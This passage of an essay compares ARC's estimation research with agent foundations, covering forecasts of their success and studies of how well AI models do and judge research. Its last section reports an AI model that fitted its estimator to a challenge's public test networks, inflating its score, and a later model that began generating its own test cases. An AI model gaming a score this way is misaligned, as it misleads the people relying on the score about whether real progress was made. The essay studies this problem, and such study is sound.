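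Schrödinger's prediction fits both accounts. He made it without a new experiment, but it could have been wrong, and biologists later confirmed it when they worked out the structure of DNA. Turing's case is harder for the critic, because no experiment showed that his machines captured the idea of a mechanical procedure. Mathematicians accepted his definition largely because several people had arrived at equivalent definitions by different routes, and because nobody could find a procedure that it missed. Agent foundations researchers could look for the same sign of success, but their definitions have not converged so far, and they don't all want the same theory.

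Wentworth disagrees with Altair. In 2022 he described a plan to make claims about how minds represent concepts, test those claims on many existing systems, and prove theorems that extend them to new kinds of systems. Experiments can show that such claims are wrong before anyone builds a dangerous AI.

### What the forecasts predict

Several people have estimated the chances of the two programs, but they were not all forecasting the same thing.

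| Source of forecast | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | about 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete |
| ARC staff, according to a former colleague | usually 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans work |
| The former colleague | much lower | ARC's ambitious plans work |
| Open Philanthropy's assessment, 2017 | about 10% | the core of agent foundations would be very helpful if researchers brought it to maturity |
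| Soares, 2022 | about a century | research like that of a few people MIRI supported leads to enough understanding to align AI, at the previous decade's pace |

Christiano's most ambitious goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including its smaller benefits, will lower that risk by only about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Even a 10% chance of halving a 20% risk would lower it further, to 19%, so he is presumably counting only the part of ARC's chance of success that depends on doing the work now.

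He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He wrote this when he returned to ARC in August 2026, so the period ends in August 2027. He did not name a result that would make ARC give up. A natural test would be whether ARC can match sampling on the AlgZoo network with 432 weights, which it has already set as a goal. If ARC still couldn't do that by then, its hopes for models with a trillion weights would look much weaker.

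Nobody seems to have published a comparable probability of completing a theory of agency in time. The 2017 figure looks the same as Christiano's, but it is the probability that the research would help if it reached maturity, so on that assessment the chance that agent foundations both matures and helps must be lower. Soares's figure of a century is an estimate of how quickly the research would progress. He allowed that it could be wrong, because an early breakthrough might lead to others, or one of fifty researchers might succeed where three to six had not. Even so, he did not expect there to be time to finish the lines of research he thought had any chance of working.

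These estimates also come from people in very different positions. Christiano runs the program he is assessing, while his former colleague had become very skeptical of it by the time he left. The estimates are too rough to show which program is more likely to succeed, but people can at least ask Christiano for results when his deadline arrives.

### What AI researchers change

Soares assumed that a few people would go on working at the same pace. AI systems now do a growing share of research, so either program could move much faster. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its technical work as possible. ARC's goal suits automation because an AI can change an estimator, measure its error for a given amount of computation, keep the change if the error falls, and repeat without needing a person to judge the result.

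AI is already good at this sort of work. *TasteVal* (2026) compares 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each task fixes the problem and the score, and the researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the experts' level.

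Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers felt confident. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

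With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues could not clearly distinguish most models from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Models seem to put too much weight on how well a proposal answers its assigned question, which may matter less than whether the idea is good. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but greater general ability may not be enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

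The test may understate what both people and models can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. The researchers' estimated agreement was also only 53% before discussion, and 68% after discussion when only confident judgments were counted. All of the proposals were for empirical research, so the results don't directly apply to conceptual work such as defining an agent, where experts would probably find it even harder to agree.

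AI can learn this kind of judgment from enough past verdicts. In another experiment, eleven leading models sorted pitches for management research into four levels of quality and were right 31% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Models trained further on journals' publication decisions did much better. Agent foundations has no comparable record, because it is a small field and people still disagree about which of its past ideas were good.

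AI could speed up the parts of agent foundations that people can state exactly. An AI that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably also help prove theorems about reflective oracles or self-trust, and a computer can check the proofs. But a proof checker can't test whether a definition captures what people mean by an agent, and Altair thinks finding such definitions is the field's main work. Christiano warns more generally that conceptual work by AI may remain "slop", made to look good in the short term, at a time when people have very little attention to spare for checking it. He takes this as a reason to prepare new approaches in advance, and the argument applies at least as well to agent foundations as to ARC.

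### Better scores without progress

ARC's advantage depends on whether its score measures the right thing. One contestant in its White-Box Estimation Challenge left nearly all the research to AI models. When the score suddenly improved, the contestant had a second model check the work and learned that the first had fitted the estimator to the public test networks. The contestant then told the models not to fit to the tests and set up agents to check the estimator. A later model began generating its own test cases, and the contestant had to restrict that too.

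Fitting the test cases is easy to forbid once someone notices it, but a method can follow every rule and still fail to serve its purpose. Many of the best published entries in one round ran the networks on a fixed set of inputs, which improved the score without explaining anything about the weights. A thousand AI researchers could refine such methods for years without bringing ARC any closer to predicting when a deceptive model will misbehave. Even a purely mechanistic method might keep improving on random networks and never work on trained ones.

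ARC can reduce this danger by choosing tests that are more like its real goal. The 432-weight network is a better test than a random one because training has given it structure. But people would still have to decide whether a successful method was mechanistic, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" that an AI could apply.

Automated research can also make failures easier to see. The same contestant's AI published a list of 69 ideas it had rejected, with the measurement that ruled out each one. People seldom document dead ends so thoroughly, and other contestants could use the list to avoid repeating them. The AI also reported that some of its analysis programs had miscalculated the estimators' bias, and that these errors had reversed at least one verdict. It published the raw data too, so that others could check which ideas had failed.
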